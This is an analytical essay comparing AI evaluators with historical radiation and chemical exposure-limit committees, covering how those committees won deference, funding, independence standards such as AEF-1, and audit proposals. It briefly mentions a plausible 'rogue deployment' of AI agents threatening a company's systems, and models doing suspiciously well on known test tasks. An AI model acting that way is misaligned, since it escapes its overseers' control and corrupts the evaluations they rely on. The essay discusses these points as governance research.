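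A state laboratory helped the American radiation committee by giving it a printer, an address and a respected name. The ACGIH and ICNIRP gained deference without such a laboratory, so one is not necessary. But the ACGIH's founders were mostly government officials, and ICNIRP had the WHO and the ILO as partners, so all three bodies benefited from the standing of official institutions. The rival commission that ICNIRP's critics set up in 2022 has qualified scientists but no comparable partner, and governments have gone on using ICNIRP's limits. They may also be doing so because the critics' position would cost phone companies more.

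Visible injury to the people asked to comply is the most intuitive condition for deference, but it is unnecessary when a limit is easy to meet. Radiologists had seen colleagues die, and they ran the machines themselves, so they had both a motive and the means to follow the rules. Uranium miners had the same motive but depended on other people to apply the rules. A radon limit had existed since 1941, but the AEC did not accept responsibility for applying it. Dozens of governments adopted ICNIRP's limits even though phone masts had not visibly injured anyone nearby. Visible injury probably matters more when compliance is difficult and nobody enforces it, as with AI evaluators.

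### Keeping a reputation

Controlling its own membership helps a body keep deference more than it helps the body win it. The ICRP took control of its membership in 1934 to keep governments from filling its seats. The ACGIH let employees of Dow and DuPont draft limits for their employers' products, and its reputation suffered after Castleman and Ziem documented this in 1988. OSHA still relied heavily on the ACGIH for its 1989 rule. The NCRP gave seats to agencies whose work it affected and lost little by doing so. ICNIRP bars members with commercial interests, but critics attack it for choosing its own successors.

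The evidence on outside money is also mixed. The Ford Foundation's grant kept the ICRP going in 1960, but the commission has also taken money from industry without losing its position. ICNIRP takes no industry money, and its critics still distrust it. The ACGIH's main problem was the company employees who helped write its limits, not its income. These committees also needed little money to stay independent because their members were volunteers. The Ford grant of $250,000 would be worth less than $3 million today, while Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on AI evaluation over five years.

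Willingness to tighten limits helped the ICRP most when the evidence changed, as it did before the cut of 1990. ICNIRP is the counterexample, since governments follow it although it has left its whole-body limit alone. Strictness can also look arbitrary. *The Scientific Basis for Occupational Exposure Limits for Hydrogen Sulphide* (2021) found that the ACGIH had reviewed nearly the same studies of this toxic gas as two European committees but recommended much lower exposures, with no clear explanation. Part of its case rested on a study of people who breathed the gas at 0.5 and 2 parts per million. Of 57 comparisons at those levels, one was statistically significant. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would be expected to produce about three:

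57 × 0.05 ≈ 2.9

A committee may be right to lower a limit based on such evidence, but it has to say that it is acting out of caution rather than on a finding.

All of the bodies left enforcement to others, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of doing so. It is more useful for judging a stricter version of the same idea, that experts should estimate harm and leave governments to decide how much to accept. In 1983 a National Academy of Sciences report (the Red Book) urged US agencies to keep these two tasks apart. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* (Bogen, 2026) credits the report with setting the terms of debate about risk for decades and recommends the same separation for AI. The advice is good, but the separation does not explain past deference. The ICRP openly combines the two tasks and has the strongest record of the three, while the ACGIH, which came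 to describe its limits as based on health alone, lost more deference.

### Respected, or merely convenient

Daniel Serwer, who began studying the history of radiation protection for his doctorate in the 1970s, gives the most favorable explanation of the ICRP's success. In his book *Strengthening International Regimes*, and in *A new book is a joy. Hackers are not*, a blog post announcing it, he attributes that success to a global community of experts who balanced the benefits of radiation against its dangers. He says challenges from rival institutions and public worry about fallout pushed the experts to tighten their limits. He thinks other technologies, including AI, could benefit from similar groups, and that adversarial disputes take over when no such group forms.

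Serwer's explanation fits the 1958 cut well but other episodes less well. The NCRP halved its limit in 1948, when it had no serious rivals and little public attention. ICNIRP has experts, a rival commission and an anxious public, yet it has not lowered its whole-body limit. The ACGIH also had experts and determined critics, but its disputes became adversarial anyway.

He also argues that the lack of legal authority made the radiation limits more resilient. This argument has some merit, because the United States could keep a looser limit for workers without breaking any treaty or leaving the system. Legal scholar Oren Perez, whose work Völkerrechtsblog discusses, is less optimistic. He argues that such bodies are unusually well placed to hold both scientific and legal authority, but that having to satisfy two different standards makes their legitimacy unstable. The blog presents Japan's experience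 with radiation standards as an example of that vulnerability.

The less flattering explanation is that people followed the limits because industry could afford them and governments found them useful. For chemicals, the best evidence comes from Roach and Rappaport, who concluded that limits justified by industrial experience reflected what factories seemed able to achieve. The NCRP worried that very low limits would discourage the use of radioactive materials. Regulators later found the cost of the ICRP's 1990 recommendations modest or tolerable. Governments that had sold mobile phone licenses had an interest in limits that let companies build networks.

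Some scholars of these standards doubt that anyone can separate the science from the interests around it. Kanetake (2017) observes that science-based standards very often come from interactions among researchers, industry representatives and governments. Rentetzi (2022) argues that diplomacy, international organizations and national ideologies helped shape radiation protection as a scientific field. That makes a pure version of Serwer's explanation unlikely, but the experts may still have had influence of their own.

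The two explanations are hard to tell apart because they predict the same behavior whenever experts recommend an affordable limit, and experts who want people to listen tend to recommend affordable limits. The geneticist Hermann Muller admitted doing this in the 1950s. Three kinds of evidence would help:

- Researchers could compare how quickly countries adopted the ICRP's 1990 limit with how many of their workers had been receiving more than 20 mSv a year. If countries with many such workers moved as fast as the rest, that would support Serwer. If they lagged, cost was probably decisive.
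- Committee minutes and drafts could reveal how often a proposed limit rose after companies objected without offering new data.
- Governments sometimes hear from credible experts who recommend a looser limit. If they keep to the established body's advice even then, convenience is a poor explanation.

The United States is now providing evidence of the third kind. Despite pressure from President Trump and from researchers at a government laboratory, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept the linear no-threshold model in its July 2026 proposal, though the proposal would drop the duty to reduce doses below the limits. The established experts kept their influence over estimates of how dangerous radiation is, partly because a change might not have survived in court, but lost influence over how much companies should spend to avoid exposure.

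Both explanations are probably partly right. Affordability limited which figures could succeed, but it doesn't explain why most governments used the one the ICRP chose. The ICRP's 1977 method could have justified a wide range of limits for workers, many of them affordable. If the same holds for AI, companies will defer to evaluators on questions such as how to run a test or fix a flaw long before they accept a recommendation that shortens their lead by months.

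### How AI evaluators measure up

| Condition | Status in late 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed unit | Unmet | Testers' results are not interchangeable |
| Finished limits to adopt | Unmet | Companies and legislators write the thresholds |
| Enforcement left to others | Met | Evaluators investigate and report |
| Official partner | Partly met | Governments endorse outside testing, but not an evaluator's limits |
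| Regulators who need expertise | Partly met | Many need it, but few have turned to evaluators |
| Control of membership | Partly met | Evaluators hire their own staff, but OpenAI approves who comes inside |
| Independent money | Partly met | Some live on donations, but donors may have stakes in AI companies |
| Revising judgments openly | Partly met | METR has disagreed with Anthropic but could not publish most of its best evidence |
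| Visible harm to those who must comply | Unmet | Outsiders would suffer most of the worst harms |

An AI company would be an early victim of a "rogue deployment" of AI agents, which METR found plausible in May. The agents would threaten the company's own systems and secrets, much as a badly shielded X-ray tube threatened the radiologist who used it. Companies are therefore more likely to follow expensive advice about this danger than about dangers such as biological weapons, where the victims would be strangers.

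Governments' lack of expertise has helped evaluators less than the history of OSHA would suggest. Governments that cannot test a model have apparently been more likely to rely on its developer than on an outside evaluator such as METR. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions in countries and regions outside the leading AI powers. Ninety rely on self-assessment, and only 30 allow for an independent third party. The independent checks that do exist mostly come from older rules on banking and data protection.

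The European Commission, on the other hand, may soon need evaluators less. Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, described draft rules that would let the Commission examine a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and the computers that host it. They would also let it demand any level of access the company gives its own employees, which is far more than most outside evaluators get. The Commission might build its own team to use that access, or it might hire outside evaluators, who would then have an official partner with legal powers.

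Donations do not fully separate evaluators from the industry. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces how wealthy investors in AI companies also fund charities that support evaluators, and how staff move among all three. Under METR's own policy, the test for a conflict is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all its details would have materially less trust in the assessment. Bak-Coleman applies that test to the whole network and suggests imagining oil companies in place of AI companies. A donor's shares influence a particular finding less than a client's fee does, since few donors will know what an evaluator is about to publish. But a foundation that got its money from AI shares is less independent of the AI industry than the Ford Foundation was of radiology.

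### Where the comparison breaks down

Röhrlich, a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency, warns in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?* that history offers lessons but no blueprints. At least four differences limit what AI evaluators can learn from the older committees.

AI companies own the models evaluators need to study, and an evaluator cannot examine an unreleased model unless the developer agrees. In the 1920s, by contrast, a national laboratory could measure an X-ray tube without asking its manufacturer, and the roentgen meant the same thing no matter who took the measurement. The chemical industry is a closer precedent, because companies held much of the evidence about their own products. Bogen recalls that DuPont's toxicologists linked PFAS, the long-lasting substances now called "forever chemicals", to enlarged livers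 in rats around 1961, and that the company suppressed the evidence.

Ownership matters more for something companies can copy and change. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research institute RAND, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found that physical assets were much easier to govern than information. Vermeer thinks a nuclear-style international system might suit AI if dangerous models need large resources and equipment that inspectors can monitor. It would fit badly if small groups can build them.

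AI capabilities also change faster than any earlier committee could have handled. The prewar radiation committee met for one day every three years. If the time horizon METR measures kept doubling every 3.6 months, as recent reports suggest, it would double ten times between meetings:

36 months ÷ 3.6 months = 10 doublings

2¹⁰ ≈ 1,000

The length of tasks that models could complete would grow about a thousandfold. That pace may not last, but even a much slower one would make an old finding unreliable. The danger of a given dose of radiation stays the same, even if scientists' estimate of it changes, whereas a small change to an AI model can alter how safe it is.

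There is no record of casualties from the worst harms AI could cause. Röhrlich notes that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, though she thinks people exaggerate how far those bombings persuaded leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. But cancers among the survivors did give the ICRP the evidence for its 1990 cut in dose limits. AI evaluators will usually have to recommend stricter limits because a model has become more capable, without evidence that it has injured anyone. Companies will find such advice easier to dispute.

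Finally, governments already have their own testing institutes, whereas the radiation committees had decades to establish themselves before official rivals appeared. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formed in November 2024, has ten members, including Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. In July 2026 it issued its first guidance, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, which AISI describes as support for third-party evaluators. The institutes could do for these evaluators what the Bureau of Standards did for Taylor's committee. They could also replace the evaluators, although the Federal Radiation Council tried something similar in 1960 and came to rely on the private committees' work.

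An official network does not automatically represent all its members. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes a joint test of AI agents to which Kenya contributed tasks on fraud and phishing. Kenya did not set the scoring, and the tests ran on another member's platform. Similarly, experts from the United States, Britain and Canada agreed on most of the 1950 radiation limits before the ICRP adopted them. Other countries followed those limits anyway, but a government has less reason to trust the result of a test it had no say in.

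### Proposals for new institutions

One early proposal would have addressed AI evaluators' two most serious gaps, the lack of a unit of measurement and the lack of safety limits. In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) listed six known outside evaluators. They complained that evaluators were too few and too similar, and that they duplicated some work while neglecting some risks. They wanted a consortium to decide which tests mattered most, accredit evaluators, develop common standards and coordinate how companies responded to a worrying result.

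Coordination could have made it easier for companies to defer. A company that delays a model alone may lose customers to its competitors, but it loses far fewer if they delay too. The plan's weakness was that developers would have been members alongside the evaluators. The NCRP withstood a similar mixture, but the ACGIH was harmed by it, and the result would have depended heavily on who drafted the standards. Evaluators, developers and governments have since formed separate groups, which makes conflicts of interest easier to see and a common limit harder to agree on.

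*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed current plan. It proposes four levels of assurance, based on how far an auditor has had to take a company's word. The first corresponds to the best current practice, and the paper calls for leading companies to reach the second soon. The top two are not yet feasible, but at the fourth an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

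These levels would help readers compare audits, but they measure confidence in the audit rather than the danger of the model, so they are not an equivalent of the roentgen. The plan does more to make auditors independent. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, companies could not shop around for a lenient auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between companies and auditors. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" could withdraw an auditing organization's accreditation, and a government would approve the nonprofit's standards.

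That arrangement would give evaluators the official partner they partly lack, but their authority would depend more on the state. The plan would also use insurance and government purchasing to encourage audits, which might work even if companies did not respect the auditors. It does not supply limits, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits need meaningful safety standards to check companies against. Several contributors worked at METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would probably gain work from the plan, though the early radiation physicists also benefited from the rules they wrote.

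*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes a narrower role, in which a licensed organization would check a particular AI service against set requirements. Its finding would apply only to the stated uses and conditions, so a favorable result would not amount to a general endorsement of the company. This role would suit a hospital choosing diagnostic software better than a government worried about what an unreleased model could do.

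Evaluators have already adopted one shared standard. The AI Evaluator Forum, a twelve-member network founded by Transluce, published a set of minimum conditions called AEF-1 on December 4, 2025. METR, Transluce and SecureBio have used it. SecureBio, for example, discloses whether it received funding for an assessment and does not let developers remove unfavorable findings. It also keeps some test tasks entirely private so it can notice when a model does suspiciously well on the others.

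In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and leaders of organizations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under these conditions, evaluators would have the same access as a company's senior risk assessors, protection against retaliation, and funding that continues after an unwelcome finding. OpenAI's November agreements provide less access than this, so the forum has not yet made its conditions the norm.

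AEF-1 also has gaps. A second article, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), points out that AEF-1's checklist covers an evaluator's current employment with the company but not recent jobs or pending offers. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months. One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic while working on METR's November assessment of the company, and METR could still answer "no" to the checklist's question about employment. Readers learned of the talks because METR went beyond the checklist and disclosed them.

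The standard also does not bar one AI company from controlling an organization that evaluates a competitor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's four assessors. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. American heart associations go further when they write treatment guidelines, letting a panelist with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

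The forum could close these gaps with a few sentences, and it already asks for much more in AEF-1 than the ACGIH did in 1993. The hope of being invited back is harder to deal with, because every evaluator has it and disclosure does not remove it.

A common fund might reduce the financial part of that problem. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pool their money, starting through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. No evaluator would then depend on the company it was testing. But the industry would still be paying and would help start the fund. The Forum also describes outside assessments as something its members arrange "where appropriate", which leaves the choice with them. A government levy distributed by an independent board would be safer, but it would need a law.

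None of the current proposals contains a finished limit. AEF-1 and the open letter are mostly about how to treat evaluators, whereas the radiation rules of 1928 covered how hospitals should protect people. Evaluators could write similar rules without waiting for a common unit. They might agree, for example, on how closely a company must monitor its internal agents, who must be able to shut them down, and how soon the company must report an incident. Regulators could copy these rules and have their own inspectors enforce them.

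### Deference that comes too early

The strongest reason for caution is that evaluators might gain deference before their science justifies it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that results apply much beyond the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that evaluations are getting less accurate as systems become more complex. Participants in a discussion that AISI summarized noted that some evaluations do not measure risk at all.

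The older committees gained deference too early several times. The ICRP's first limit rested on thin evidence and was far looser than today's. OSHA turned the ACGIH's 1968 list into law before anyone had checked it properly, and chemical companies later cited the ACGIH's values to defend themselves against injured workers. Brundage and colleagues say one advantage of AI audits is that businesses could use them to show in advance that they had taken reasonable care. If the audit was weak, a business would be using the same defense as the chemical companies.

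Waiting for better science also leaves the decision to release each model, for now, with the company selling it. An outside judgment based on imperfect tests can be better than the developer's own. The radiation committees' early figures were poor, but the committees lasted long enough to correct them, and governments mostly accepted the corrections. OSHA made the mistake of adopting limits without an easy way to adopt later revisions.

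AI evaluators could reduce this danger by putting an expiry date on their findings. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar rule, under which a conclusion lapses automatically once its main assumptions no longer hold. A company that had trained a stronger model could not keep citing last year's favorable report.
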